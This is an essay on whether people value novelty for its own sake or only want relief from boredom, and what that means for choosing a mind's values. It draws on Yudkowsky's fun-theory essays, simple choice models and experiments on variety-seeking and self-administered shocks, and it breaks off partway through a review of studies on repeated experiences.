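# Whether People Value Novelty for Its Own Sake or Only Want to Be Less Bored, and What Follows for Choosing an Agent's Values

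## The claim that novelty is a basic human value, and the objection to it

Boredom is an unpleasant state of restlessness and lack of interest in what one is doing. A person bored by filling in a tax form wants the boredom to go away so that she can finish. The same person probably likes new music and new places, and would hate to spend the rest of her life repeating one day. Writers on human values disagree about whether all this is a single attitude, in which she values novelty and boredom is how it feels to go without it. Some hold that people value new experience for its own sake, and that a future without it would be nearly worthless however content its inhabitants were. Others answer that people only want to be less bored, and that new experience is the usual cure.

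Van Tilburg, Elpidorou and Danckert define boredom as wanting to engage the mind and failing, and treat it as a signal that a person is making poor use of her mind. If they are right, boredom includes an unmet desire, and someone bored by a tax form could get relief in more than one way. She might become interested in the form, put it aside and call a friend, or stop minding and keep filling it in with no urge to do anything else. Losing the urge would be a change in her own wants, and much of the dispute about novelty concerns whether people would welcome a change like that, and what it would show if they did.

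### Kinds of value and orders of desire

People value something intrinsically when they want it for its own sake, and instrumentally when they want it only because it leads to something else. Finishing a tax form has instrumental value because it avoids a fine, and without the fine there would be no reason to finish. Most people value a friend's company intrinsically, since they would want it even if the friend could do nothing for them. To test whether people value novelty intrinsically, we can ask whether anyone would still want new experiences that relieved no boredom and taught nothing useful.

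Philosophers also sort desires by their objects. A first-order desire is a desire for something other than a desire, such as wanting to stop filling in the form. A second-order desire is a desire to have, lack or act on a desire, such as wishing one wanted to finish it. The woman at the table has both, and they conflict. The LessWrong Wiki's *Fun theory*, an entry on the study of what makes a life enjoyable and worth living, gives a starker example. It suggests that people who could rewrite their own values might remove bloodlust, which on reflection they wish they lacked, and keep their curiosity and love of learning.

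Bloodlust also shows why the two distinctions need separate names. A man might want violence for its own sake and still wish he did not. So even proving that people want novelty for its own sake would not show whether they approve of wanting it. Second-order desires can be instrumental, too. The woman's only reason for wishing she wanted to finish the form may be that she would then be in bed by ten.

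### A steady flow of new things to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and human values, made an unusually strong case for novelty in *In Praise of Boredom* (January 2009), an essay in a series on fun theory. He asked which human qualities matter so much that losing any one of them would lose most of the expected value of the future. He called listing them a fool's errand because human nature is so complicated, but then named three: sympathy, boredom and consciousness. He added that humans might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these few qualities.

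"Boredom" in that list refers to a value. In a companion essay, *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky describes it as the desire not to do the same thing over and over. This is a standing preference about how a life should go, and a person could have it even on a day when nothing bored her. The woman with the tax form, by contrast, has an unpleasant feeling. Yudkowsky uses one word for both, but most of what follows depends on keeping the preference and the feeling apart.

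For him, whether an activity counts as "the same thing" depends on learning. To a first approximation, an activity is new if it contains something learnable that a person's earlier insights do not cover. Playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever fails the test. So does playing it with the pixels in a slightly different colour each time, because the player still has nothing to learn. A stream of die rolls would presumably fail as well, since nobody learns anything from the next number even though they cannot predict it.

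Yudkowsky holds that repetition is harmless in two kinds of activity, and that people should not want to get bored with either. The first kind is so basic, or allows so few variations, that a person cannot avoid repeating it, and everything more interesting depends on it. Breathing, cell division and obeying the laws of physics are examples. The second kind is so general that a person can do it constantly and still have an immense range of particular things to do, and so close to her identity or values that she would not be herself without it. His examples include thinking and changing one's beliefs in response to evidence. A scientist would be wrong to grow sick of following the evidence and decide to believe whatever she read on an anonymous message board. On this view, people should seek novelty at the levels in between, which include the video game.

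Yudkowsky illustrates the danger of boredom at the wrong level with an imaginary conscious chess program. It is content as it meets new opponents and new positions. Then it gains the ability to watch its own code run, and sees the same few steps repeat: score the position, sort the possible moves, and look one move further along the best. The chess is as varied as before, but all of it now looks to the program like one repeated act. Yudkowsky admits to a small fear that fully understanding intelligence would affect him the same way, though he does not expect it to. Knowing in outline how learning works has not made learning dull for him, and a mind able to edit itself could prevent itself from getting bored with its own workings, just as people don't get bored with breathing.

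One commenter under *In Praise of Boredom* thought a single rule could replace the two exemptions, namely that people do not get bored with what they do only as a means to something else. This would explain why players do not tire of making Mario jump. The tax form is a counterexample, since the woman fills it in only as a means and it bores her badly. The commenter's alternative, that people get bored only with activities they do consciously, fits the examples better, because people mostly breathe without noticing, while the woman is conscious of filling in the form.

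Yudkowsky's scheme of levels is meant to describe how boredom should work in the long run. He expects the boredom people feel now to respond to cruder cues, such as predictability, repetition and perceived effort. But he also makes the factual claim that a steady trickle of mid-level novelty is a "terminal value", meaning an intrinsic one. He holds that people now explore for the sake of exploring, whatever the evolutionary origin of the preference.

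He does not think every mind must share this preference for novelty, or the human standard for what counts as the same. Aliens who found a new shade of pixel novel enough would seem to a human visitor to do the same thing forever. Aliens with a stricter standard might look at one day of one person's life and not bother with anybody else. A reader could accept all of this as a sensible design for an emotion and still doubt that people have the preference, or that they are glad to have it.

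### People only want to be less bored

The objection is that people seek novelty only to relieve boredom, and do not value valuing it. The woman with the tax form is bored and takes no pride in it. If she could switch the boredom off, she would, and then get on with the form. The objector takes her to be typical. On this account, people dislike being bored and seek new things to make it stop, much as they scratch to stop an itch, and scratching doesn't show that they value the itch. The objector concludes that without boredom the demand for new things would disappear, and hardly anyone would want it back.

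The objector makes a claim about motive, that people want new things only to relieve boredom, and a claim about approval, that they would give up their interest in novelty if they could. Either claim could be true without the other. A traveller might love new places for their own sake but wish he didn't, because his restlessness has ended his friendships. Someone else might go out only to escape boredom and be glad that boredom gets her out of the house.

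A writer in the magazine New Philosopher suggests that the love of novelty could be "little more than a desire to suppress boredom". In the discussion under *Utopic Nightmares*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong about what a perfected world would be like, one participant argues that people value new experiences now because they would be bored without the prospect of them. The participant adds that future beings who could fundamentally alter their preferences might not need new experiences at all. This argument is very close to the objection, but it leaves out the person who already wants to be rid of her boredom.

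Readers who disagreed in the comments on *In Praise of Boredom* raised other objections. One pointed to the many people who are happy to keep winning by the same method year after year. When such people want a new car every year, this reader thought, they want the status, not to learn anything from the car. Another mentioned players who enjoy the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times. Both doubted that people want Yudkowsky's kind of novelty as much as he supposes. The objector can grant that they do, since even a strong desire for novelty could still be only a desire to relieve boredom.

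A later commenter there addressed the question of approval more directly and took Yudkowsky's side. Using a borrowed division of motivation into wanting, liking and approving, the commenter wrote that the three are in relative harmony in the case of boredom: as people get used to an experience, they like it less and seek it less often, and they strongly approve of the exploring and learning that boredom leads to. But a person can approve of exploring and learning without approving of boredom, so the woman at the table could agree with the commenter about exploration and still press the switch.

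### Changing a mind, or making one

No one can switch off boredom at present, so most people don't need to decide whether they value novelty for its own sake. Anyone who could change a mind's preferences, or make a new mind, would need to decide. *Utopic Nightmares* imagines a time when further technical progress no longer justifies the discomfort that drives it, and suggests that people might then edit boredom out of their lives, or let each person control when and how to feel it.

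If the objector is right, editing out boredom does little harm, because any interest in novelty that disappears with it was valuable only as relief. If Yudkowsky is right, an edit that also removed that interest would take away one of the things that made those people's lives good, and they might never notice the loss. Another participant in the discussion called it morally repugnant to alter one's own mind so as to stop caring about learning new things. The LessWrong Wiki entry likewise lists curiosity among the values to keep. The objector thinks the tax form example shows that boredom belongs with bloodlust, among the things to remove.

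A reply to that essay, *Against Against Boredom*, contains a small model of what such an edit would do. An agent keeps an estimate, V, of how many future states it can still reach, and chooses actions that raise V. Its pleasure or pain at each step, R, is the change in V plus a constant:

R = (change in V) + c

When V stops rising, the agent feels only c, which is misery if c is negative and bliss if c is positive. In the model, that misery is boredom. An engineer who changed c from negative to positive would cure the boredom without changing V, so the writer concludes that the edit would improve the agent's feelings but not its well-being. This assumes that V represents well-being. Someone who thinks new possibilities matter only because they prevent boredom would reject that assumption and say that the engineer had fixed the only problem.

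The designer of a new mind also can't consult it beforehand, and whether the finished mind approves of novelty will depend on how the designer built it. The designer can't expect a preference for novelty to arise on its own, either. *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, considers an artificial mind bent on making as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. It argues that by default the mind would never tire of them, since the human sense of fun is an accident of human biology and ancestry. *Value is Fragile* describes a less alien mind, which has almost every human value except novelty and spends the rest of time replaying a single excellent experience.

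Yudkowsky adds in the same essay that a value lost in this way does not come back, because no one is left who wants it. This applies to a person who edits her own values as well as to an artificial mind. Once she stops caring about novelty, she has no motive of her own to start again, so she would have to decide whether it was worth caring about before making the change.

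## Four desires that look like valuing novelty

Anyone deciding whether to edit out her interest in novelty needs to know what that interest consists of, and she can't always tell from what she does. *A Dynamic Attribute Satiation Model of Variety Seeking Behavior* (McAlister, 1981) describes a week of one woman's soft drinks. She drank Coke on Monday and Tuesday, Dr Pepper on Wednesday, 7-Up on Thursday, Pepsi on Friday and club soda on Saturday. Only the 7-Up was a change of pace, though the whole week looks like a love of variety. She chose the Dr Pepper because it was cheap that day, the Pepsi because there was no Coke, and the club soda to mix with Scotch.

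Even a wish for a change of pace could come from several desires. Suppose a woman who orders the same curry every Friday asks one week for a dish she has never eaten. She may want novelty itself, and so prefer the dish because it is new to her, even if it tastes no better. She may be bored and want the boredom to stop. The curry may no longer taste as good as it did. Or she may want to know what the other dish is like. The objector, who thinks people want new things only to relieve boredom, is right about her only in the second case, though she would place the same order in all four.

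### Novelty, relief, fading pleasures and knowledge

*Testing the need for novelty as a candidate need in basic psychological needs theory* (González-Cutre, Romero-Elías and colleagues, 2020) defines a need for novelty as the need to experience something a person has not experienced before, or something that departs from her everyday routine. It proposes adding this need to the theory's three established basic needs of autonomy, competence and connection with other people. By the theory's criteria, meeting a basic need should do people good whether or not they value it, as vitamins do. So someone could need novelty but never want it for its own sake.

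Boredom is more like hunger, according to Seiler and Dan's *Boredom and curiosity* (2024). A hungry person will eat almost anything, and a bored person will do almost anything that gives her mind more to work with, including things she would normally avoid. She wants to stop what she is doing, but has no specific alternative in mind. If the woman in the restaurant wants only relief, a phone call from a friend would do as well as an unfamiliar dish. New things don't always relieve boredom, either. Seiler and Dan point out that people also get bored with random events, which they can't make sense of.

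Fading pleasure is easy to mistake for boredom, because both make the usual thing less attractive. McAlister's model shows how pleasure could fade and recover in someone who is never bored. A drinker carries a running total of each quality she gets from soft drinks, such as caffeine. Each drink adds to the total, and half of the total disappears by the next day. She also has an ideal level, and a drink appeals to her less the further it would leave her from that level:

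appeal = −w × (amount left over + amount in the drink − ideal)²

Here w is how much the quality matters to her. In McAlister's example, a Coke has 9 units of caffeine. Suppose the drinker's ideal is 10. Monday's Coke brings her to 9 units, and Tuesday's brings her to 13.5, of which 6.75 remain on Wednesday. A third Coke would then take her 5.75 units over her ideal, while a drink without caffeine would leave her only 3.25 short, so she switches. By Thursday she wants Coke again. She doesn't have to care about change to do this, and she would drink Coke every day if it went on appealing to her as it did on Monday.

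There is a way to tell boredom from satiation by looking at what has lost its appeal. According to van Trijp (1995), in *Variety-seeking in product choice behavior*, boredom lowers the appeal of the particular item a person chose last, so someone bored with Coke might be happy with Pepsi. Satiation lowers the appeal of a quality wherever it turns up. Someone who has had enough sweetness won't want Pepsi either. (Van Trijp's "boredom" is a drop in how much a person enjoys an item, and doesn't have to feel unpleasant.)

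Curiosity, by contrast, makes the untried dish more attractive and leaves the curry as good as ever. Seiler and Dan compare it to appetite, because it draws a person towards a particular thing she doesn't know. People can also want knowledge for its own sake. According to *Broad brain networks support curiosity-motivated incidental learning of naturalistic dynamic stimuli*, they will make a small sacrifice, or risk an electric shock, for information they can't use.

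Most new things also teach people something, so wanting novelty and wanting knowledge are hard to separate. *Distinct motivations to seek out information in healthy individuals and problem gamblers* treats them as separate motives. A woman who wants novelty has to choose a restaurant she has never visited, but if she wants to know which restaurant in town is best, she may learn more by going back to one she tried on a bad night.

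Yudkowsky's definition in *In Praise of Boredom* joins novelty and learning again, because an activity counts as new only if there is something to learn from it. One reader reported watching *King Kong* and *Halloween* repeatedly, partly because there was something new to notice each time. Another replied that a different word may be needed if "novelty" covers watching the same film over and over.

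In research on consumer choice, van Trijp reserves the term "variety-seeking" for switching that people do for the sake of variation itself. This excludes switching to get something else, such as a product that suits the occasion better, but includes switching out of boredom, satiation or curiosity. Someone who only wants to be less bored, as the objector claims people do, therefore counts as a variety-seeker, so finding many variety-seekers in this sense would not be evidence against the objector.

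### Variety without novelty, and novelty that is only felt

González-Cutre and colleagues use the example of a gym to separate novelty from variety. Someone who alternates between machines she already knows has variety but no novelty. Novelty is also possible without much variety, as when a birdwatcher sees a new species every morning from the same bench.

A fixed set of options can also keep providing variety after it has stopped providing novelty. Someone can alternate between two dishes indefinitely, but each dish is new only the first time. McAlister cites older experiments in which people chose repeatedly from a set of unfamiliar things. They first explored the set systematically, then alternated among a few favourites. From the later choices alone, an observer could tell that these people liked variety, but not whether they still wanted anything new.

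Something can also feel new without being new. *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* mentions that manufacturers regularly sell the same product, or nearly the same one, in new packaging. The product feels new to the shopper but hardly is. Something can also be new without feeling new, as when a listener who can't tell folk tunes apart hears a new one without noticing. González-Cutre and colleagues allow a borderline case, in which something a person hasn't met for a long time can satisfy the need for novelty. A song the person hasn't heard for twenty years isn't new, but it may feel new, and it is a change.

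### Two diners with the same habits

Two hypothetical diners eat every night at a restaurant with two dishes. For both, dish A is worth 10 and dish B is worth 7. One, the relief-seeker, gets bored if she repeats yesterday's dish, and the boredom subtracts 5. The other, the variety-lover, is never bored at dinner but values having something different from yesterday, so a change adds 5. A commenter under *In Praise of Boredom* suggested valuing food in roughly the variety-lover's way, by attaching value to a whole sequence, such as strawberries on Tuesday and blueberries on Wednesday, rather than to each portion of strawberries.

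After the first day, their average daily scores are:

| | Alternating A and B | Eating A every day | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief-seeker | 8.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Variety-lover | 13.5 | 10 | 3.5 |

Both alternate, and both prefer alternating by the same margin. This is not an accident of the numbers. Their scores for any dinner after the first are:

relief-seeker = worth of the dish − 5 if it repeats yesterday's

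variety-lover = worth of the dish + 5 if it differs from yesterday's

Every dinner either repeats yesterday's or differs from it, so the variety-lover's score is always 5 higher than the other diner's. Adding 5 to every option can't change which is best, so the two diners will make the same choice from any menu and pay the same amount to avoid a repeat.

An observer who sees only choices can't tell how much of a dinner's value comes from the food and how much from the change. Paying the variety-lover and the relief-seeker to skip dinner therefore wouldn't reliably distinguish them. The variety-lover might demand more money because they get more out of each evening, but a variety-lover who liked the food less, and valued A at 5 and B at 2, would have the same scores as the relief-seeker for every dinner after the first.

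Models of consumer behaviour face the same difficulty. *Positioning and Pricing in a Variety Seeking Market* represents variety seeking as a fall in what customers will pay for the product they bought last time. This is the relief-seeker's penalty, but a bonus for changing would explain the same switching. Van Trijp complains that many models built on purchase histories can show whether people switched but not why. The pricing paper adds that switching may understate the desire for variety, because firms cut prices to keep customers who might otherwise leave.

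Some economists have defined preferences by choices, so that X counts as at least as good as Y for a person if she picks X when Y is also available. By that definition the two diners have the same preferences, and there is nothing more to find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* objects that preferences are states of mind, while choices are actions. It adds that people have preferences about things they can't choose, such as which lottery prize they win. The relief-seeker's wish to be rid of her boredom is a preference of this kind, as long as no cure is available to her.

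### A pill that ends boredom

Now suppose a pill ends boredom and takes away the urge to change dishes, so anyone who takes it eats A every day. The relief-seeker averages 8.5 a day by alternating and would get 10 on the pill, so she takes it and gains 1.5. The variety-lover would also get 10 on the pill, but he gets 13.5 now, so he refuses because he would lose 3.5 a day. He is judging by his present values. Whether he should is a separate question, since he would not miss the variety after taking the pill.

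The pill doesn't distinguish the variety-lover from a diner whose pleasure fades. This diner is never bored and doesn't care about change, but any dish is worth 5 less to her if she ate it yesterday, because it doesn't taste as good. Her scores are the same as the relief-seeker's. But the pill wouldn't stop the taste from fading, so on it she would eat A every day at 5 instead of averaging 8.5. She would lose 3.5 a day, so she refuses it, as the variety-lover does. If the pill also kept A tasting as good as it did the first time, she would gain 1.5 a day and take it, while the variety-lover would still refuse. A diner who wanted only knowledge would eat A every day once she knew both dishes well, with or without a pill.

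Most people probably have mixed motives. Suppose a diner gains b from a change and loses 5 − b from a repeat. Alternating gives her 8.5 + b and eating A every day gives her 5 + b. The difference is 3.5 whatever b is, so we can't infer the mixture from her choices at dinner. The pill gives her 10, so she should take it if b is less than 1.5 and refuse it if b is more. Taking it shows that she values variety less than eating her favourite dish every night without getting bored, but she may still value variety for its own sake.

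Refusing the pill may be mere caution. Bench and Lench (2013), in *On the Function of Boredom*, argue that boredom prompts people to drop a goal that no longer benefits them and take up another. *The bright side of boredom* similarly argues that people without boredom would stay trapped in unfulfilling situations. A relief-seeker who believed this might refuse the pill and keep her boredom purely as a means, just as she would refuse a drug that ended all pain because she might not notice when she burned herself. Even a small risk could put her off, since a one-in-ten chance of ending up 15 a day worse off outweighs a gain of 1.5.

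A pill that worked only at dinner and wore off after a month would remove most of this worry. If someone knew that A would taste as good as ever with the pill and still refused it, her refusal would be much better evidence that she values variety for its own sake.

Strictly, the example is about variety rather than novelty, because both dishes are familiar after two dinners. To make it about novelty, the restaurant must keep inventing dishes, and the bonus and penalty must depend on whether the diner has ever eaten a dish before, rather than on whether she ate it yesterday. Each new dish is worth 7 before any bonus or penalty, and the kitchen never serves it again, so trying it doesn't help the diner choose later dinners. The relief-seeker now loses 5 on any dish she has eaten before, and the novelty-lover gains 5 on any dish he hasn't. She gets 7 a day from ordering a new dish every night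 and 5 from eating A, while he gets 12 and 10. Both order the new dish, by the same margin of 2. On the pill, both would eat A and get 10 a day, which is 3 more than she gets without it and 2 less than he does.

*Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* describes a bonus similar to the one in this example. Robotics researchers often give artificial agents a made-up reward for novel options, because calculating the true value of exploration takes too much work. So a novelty bonus can have a practical purpose even when the agent that receives it treats new things as rewarding in themselves.

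The new version of the example also makes curiosity a possible motive again. A curious diner might order each new dish just to find out what it tasted like, and refuse the pill so that she could keep finding out. We could try to exclude her by making sure the dishes taught her nothing, but on Yudkowsky's definition they would then no longer be new.

### Felt novelty, and novelty for people who aren't bored

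Another test is to offer someone the feeling of novelty without the real thing. Suppose the restaurant has drops that make the usual curry seem like something the diner has never tasted, and she knows what they do. She can have the curry with the drops or an actual new dish, which costs the same and is equally good to eat. She has a reason to insist on the new dish if she wants actual novelty or wants to know what other dishes are like, but not if she wants only relief from boredom or only the pleasure that the curry has lost.

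Shoppers who buy an old product in new packaging think they are getting something new, so their purchases don't show that they would settle for the feeling of novelty alone.

A diner who insists on the new dish may want novelty or knowledge, or may just dislike fooling herself, and the test can't separate these motives. A diner who is happy with the drops may want the feeling of newness for its own sake or as a cure for boredom. Offering her the pill as well would help separate these two. If she refuses it, even when she knows it is safe and the curry will taste as good as ever, she seems to want the feeling of newness and not just an end to boredom.

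We can also ask whether people would pay for novelty when they aren't bored. This bears directly on the objector's claim about motive, while the pill is more about whether people would give up their interest in novelty if they could. The theory that González-Cutre and colleagues use similarly requires a basic need to be a "growth need" and not a "deficit need", which operates only when other needs go unmet. On the objector's account, interest in novelty is like a deficit need, since it appears only when people lack something else. This is hard to check from ordinary behaviour. *Beyond Autonomy, Competence, and Relatedness* notes that earlier research consistently links seeking novelty with avoiding boredom.

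Suppose the woman in the restaurant is absorbed in conversation and still enjoys her curry, but pays a pound to swap it for a strange dish that she expects to taste no better. She isn't bored, so she can't be paying to relieve boredom, but she may be paying to prevent it later. The participant in the *Utopic Nightmares* discussion who thought people would be bored without the prospect of new experiences would probably explain her payment this way. The woman may also be curious. Seiler and Dan think nobody can be bored and curious at the same moment, so by choosing someone who isn't bored we may have chosen someone who is curious.

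We could rule out the fear of later boredom by first giving her a different pill that permanently ended the feeling of boredom and left her other wants unchanged. If the objector is right, she would then stop paying for new dishes. If she kept paying, relief from boredom could not be her only motive, though curiosity might still explain her choice.

If she won't pay for novelty, we can conclude little, because she may already have all she wants this week. Similarly, people who value their friends for their own sake don't pay for company every evening.

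Because people's choices can have many explanations, some researchers also ask about their motives. Van Trijp recorded consumers' reasons for switching brands as well as the switches. Seiler and Dan recommend giving people questionnaires about boredom and curiosity along with a choice between a varied option and a monotonous one. Curiosity probably explains the choices if the most curious people choose the varied option most often, and boredom probably does if people choose it more when they feel more bored. But self-reports can be biased, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways of understanding them. The first treats an answer as another piece of behaviour, which may reflect other preferences, such as a wish for status. A diner might say that she loves new food because she wants to seem adventurous. The second treats the answer as a report from someone with special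 access to her own mind, which makes it harder to explain how the answer could be false.

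## What experiments show about boredom, variety and repetition

In response to *In Praise of Boredom*, the economist Robin Hanson said that people happily win by the same method year after year and want new cars only for the status. He suspected that Yudkowsky had described his own idea of boredom and not the human one.

One reader replied that Hanson had overlooked everyday variety, since his successful people presumably don't eat the same food every day or see the same film each time they go to the cinema. Another suspected that their lives do change enough from year to year to teach them something, and that they would find a world as static as one level of a video game unbearable. This reader admitted that many people don't act from day to day as though novelty mattered much, and suggested that they value it mainly when they think about life in the abstract.

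When people vary their lunches, that shows only that they like variety. A man who rotates five familiar sandwiches learns nothing from them, so his choices aren't evidence that he wants novelty in Yudkowsky's sense.

Some evidence suggests that people choose variety partly to impress others. Ariely, in *Sequential Variety-Seeking in Group Settings*, tracked food and drink orders and found that people eating together chose more varied dishes than a random sample of individual orders would contain. With beer, the effect disappeared when people had to choose individually. With wine, people were partly gathering information and partly trying to seem unique. But this is variety among the people at a table, not in what one person eats over time, and a man who orders lamb because his friends ordered chicken and fish may eat lamb every week.

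Keinan and Kivetz (2010), in *Productivity orientation*, propose that some consumers collect new experiences to build an "experiential CV", because they want to use their time productively. These consumers need not be bored or care what other people think. They want new experiences as accomplishments rather than for their own sake.

### Electric shocks in an empty room

Wilson et al. (2014), in *Challenges of the disengaged mind*, asked people to sit alone for six to fifteen minutes, with no phone or pen, and entertain themselves with their thoughts. In the first six of their eleven studies, 146 students rated the experience 5.1 on average, on a nine-point scale that combined enjoyment, entertainment and freedom from boredom. In another study, 30 people spent the time at home. Those who could read, listen to music or browse the web rated it 6.9, compared with 3.2 for those who could only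 think.

The best-known study added a button that gave an electric shock. Fifty-five students felt the shock beforehand, and 42 of them said they would pay something out of an imaginary five dollars not to feel it again. These 42 then each spent fifteen minutes alone with the button. Twelve of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once, and one man did it 190 times. Wilson et al. concluded that many people shocked themselves because they found being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant.

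If that is right, it supports the objector. People who will take a shock to escape the boredom of an empty room might do almost anything for the same reason, and the shock wasn't new to them.

Critics doubted that the students were so unhappy. Nelson (2014), in *Maybe people actually enjoy being alone with their thoughts*, reanalysed data from nine of the studies and found that 69.6% of 663 people called the thinking period at least "somewhat enjoyable". Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, added that even the students who would pay to avoid the shock rated it only slightly unpleasant, at 4.1 on a nine-point scale where 5 was neutral. Of the 18 who pressed the button, 14 said they were curious about the shock or interested in its effects, and 4 mentioned boredom. Twelve of them had been thinking about pleasant things such as friends and beach holidays.

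Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that they too had expected people to enjoy thinking, but had changed their minds as the data came in. FORRT's *Just think*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two successful replications of the original paper, from 2018 and 2023. But getting the same behaviour again wouldn't settle the dispute, because the critics mostly accept the data and disagree about why people pressed the button.

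In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) reasoned that people who only want to escape their thoughts should choose the mildest distraction on offer. In four experiments, they adjusted an electric shock for each person so that it was slightly painful.

| Experiment | People | Set-up | Shocked themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | Buttons for a familiar, a weaker, a stronger and a random shock | 88.6% |
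| 2 | 59 | The same buttons, but people tried each one beforehand | 79.7% |
| 3 | 34 | A button that did nothing replaced the random shock | 88.2% |
| 4 | 91 | One button and six minutes, with prompts for pleasant thoughts, unpleasant thoughts or neither | 59.3% |

In the third experiment, people gave themselves shocks even though they could press a button that did nothing. The median number of presses was 13.5 for the mild shock, 7.5 for the familiar one, 5.5 for the strong one and 6.5 for the button that did nothing. In the fourth experiment, people with pleasant thoughts to dwell on were about as likely to shock themselves as people with unpleasant ones.

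Eder and colleagues think many participants were simply curious about the shocks. Many of them said so afterwards, and in the first experiment most people tried every kind. The timing in the third experiment also fits this explanation. People waited 47 seconds on average before first pressing a button, and they pressed less often as the minutes went by, although boredom would presumably have grown.

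The drop from 88.6% in the first experiment to 79.7% in the second is weaker evidence for curiosity than it looks. Eder and colleagues expected fewer people to press once they had tried all the buttons, and they report a statistically significant drop. But their result matches a calculation that treats the 88.6% as exact, when it is an estimate from 70 people. If we allow for chance in both figures, a drop at least this large would occur about one time in twelve even if trying the buttons made no difference. The median number of shocks also rose from 10 to 22, which is odd if trying the buttons had already satisfied some of people's curiosity.

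Eder and colleagues also concede that a strong shock may just be a better distraction than a weak one, so people could choose it to escape the monotony. Other experiments tie the shocks to boredom more directly. *In search of boredom* (Danckert and Elpidorou, 2023) reviews studies in which people who were made bored shocked themselves more often than people who were made sad. Sadness is unpleasant too, so the bored people were probably not just trying to escape a bad mood.

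I think both motives were at work. Someone who presses a button to find out what a strong shock feels like wants knowledge, which is a problem for the claim that people seek new things only to relieve boredom. But the participants had nothing else to do, and an objector can fairly ask how many would have been curious about electric shocks if they'd had something good to read.

### Boredom as a call to act

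Danckert and Elpidorou think the discomfort of boredom prompts people to change what they are doing or how they are attending to it. In their view, people feel bored when their mental engagement falls outside a "Goldilocks zone", the range that suits them at a given time. Sitting in an empty room engages people too little. A lecture full of unfamiliar ideas can also be boring if the listener can't make sense of any of them.

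According to a rival theory, boredom is specifically a drive towards novelty. As the feelings from an activity fade, the bored person wants a different feeling, even a worse one. Researchers found support for this by boring some people with pleasant stimuli and others with unpleasant ones; each group tended to choose the opposite kind next. The theory would explain why people do harmful things out of boredom.

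Danckert and Elpidorou think the need for novelty explains only part of what boredom is like. New things don't always relieve boredom. Familiar activities can be absorbing, and a regular family meal can be meaningful without being new. Some people also get bored very easily but do nothing about it, which is puzzling if all they need is something new, since that usually isn't hard to find.

On another theory, people get bored when they could be doing something better. One experiment left some people in an empty room and others in a room with things they weren't allowed to touch, such as a half-finished Lego puzzle. The second group was more bored. On this theory, the woman with the tax form might be less bored if her friend's number weren't in her phone. Danckert and Elpidorou reply that effort and tiredness also increase when people are missing out on something better, so missing out can't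 be what distinguishes boredom from effort and tiredness. They also mention tax returns, as a task people have to do whatever else is on offer.

If Danckert and Elpidorou are right, a bored person wants engagement, and novelty is one way to get it. The objector can accept this, because she claims only that people use novelty to relieve boredom, not that it always works. But her view then implies that someone absorbed in familiar work should have no interest in anything new, except perhaps to avoid being bored later. Experiments that begin by boring people can't test this prediction.

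### Planning more variety than people later want

In experiments on snacks and songs, people choose between pleasant things, and most of these experiments are about variety rather than novelty. Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, start from an experiment by Itamar Simonson in which people chose three snacks to eat on three different days. Of those who chose all three in advance, 64% picked three different snacks, compared with 9% of those who chose each snack on the day. Similarly, families chose more variety when they bought a lot of yogurt at once, often including unusual flavours that they never bought separately.

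A person can have sensible reasons to plan for variety. She might be unsure what she will like and want to avoid getting three bad snacks. She might want to find out what the other snacks taste like. Or she might want variety just as much when she chooses day by day, but forget what she had last time.

Read and Loewenstein repeated the snack experiment with changes designed to test these three explanations, and none held up. They let some people taste every snack before choosing, which should have reduced their uncertainty. They gave others samples straight after they chose, so they didn't need a varied selection to learn about the snacks. They reminded some of the people who chose week by week what they had already picked.

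Read and Loewenstein concluded that people choose more variety in advance for two other reasons. The first is time contraction. People who plan ahead imagine the snacks as closer together than they will be, so they expect to be tired of Monday's snack by the time they get another. The second is choice bracketing. People who make three choices together treat them as a package and pick different snacks, but they pick their favourite when they make one choice at a time.

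People can be wrong about how repetition will change their liking for something. Daniel Kahneman and Jackie Snell had people eat a bowl of yogurt at a set time on seven consecutive days while listening to the same piece of music. On the first day, people predicted that they would like both much less by the end of the week. They ended up liking the yogurt more on the last day than on the first, and their liking for the music fell less than they had expected.

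Time contraction is a mistake about satiation, so the variety people plan because of it is no evidence either way on whether they value variety for its own sake. Bracketing is harder to interpret. Read and Loewenstein count it as a bias, but a person who cares about having a varied week can see the whole week only when she plans it. But if she valued variety strongly, we might expect her to keep some of it when choosing day by day. The 9% figure suggests that few people wanted three different snacks that much, though some of the rest may have alternated between two.

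In other experiments, people chose too much variety even when they picked each item as they went along. Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman (1999), in *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety*, found that people switched to options, such as songs, that they liked less, although they would have enjoyed repeating a favourite more. Satiation or boredom can't easily explain this, because a favourite that had gone stale or become boring would have been less enjoyable than the switch.

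Ratner and colleagues found no sign that a worse song makes the next good one sound better, which might have explained why people choose variety. They found that people enjoyed varied sequences less at the time than sequences of favourites, but looked back on them more favourably. So people may choose variety for the sake of the memory. Or they may value a varied sequence as a whole, as the commenter suggested with the example of strawberries on Tuesday and blueberries on Wednesday, in which case the later judgement reflects something that moment-by-moment ratings miss. The later judgement could also be a mistake.

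Brown and Feinberg (2004) reanalysed the same data in *A Variety of Effects* and found that variety affected people's enjoyment more than Ratner and colleagues had reported. They agree that people remember varied sequences more favourably, but suggest this may come from what people heard rather than the setting in which they chose it. If variety changes how much people enjoy a song, the experiment is less clear evidence that people give up enjoyment to get variety.

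*Is variety the spice of life* describes another of Ratner and colleagues' experiments, in which people heard 45 seconds of a favourite song fifteen times in little more than eleven minutes. They enjoyed it much less after only the sixth play. The yogurt eaters had a day between bowls, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

### Repeats that turn out better than expected

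In *Enjoy It Again*, O'Brien (2019) asked whether people underestimate how much they will enjoy doing something a second time. He ran seven studies with 3,356 participants. In the first three, everyone visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, and others did it again. The people who repeated the activity enjoyed it more than the predictors expected, even where their enjoyment fell.

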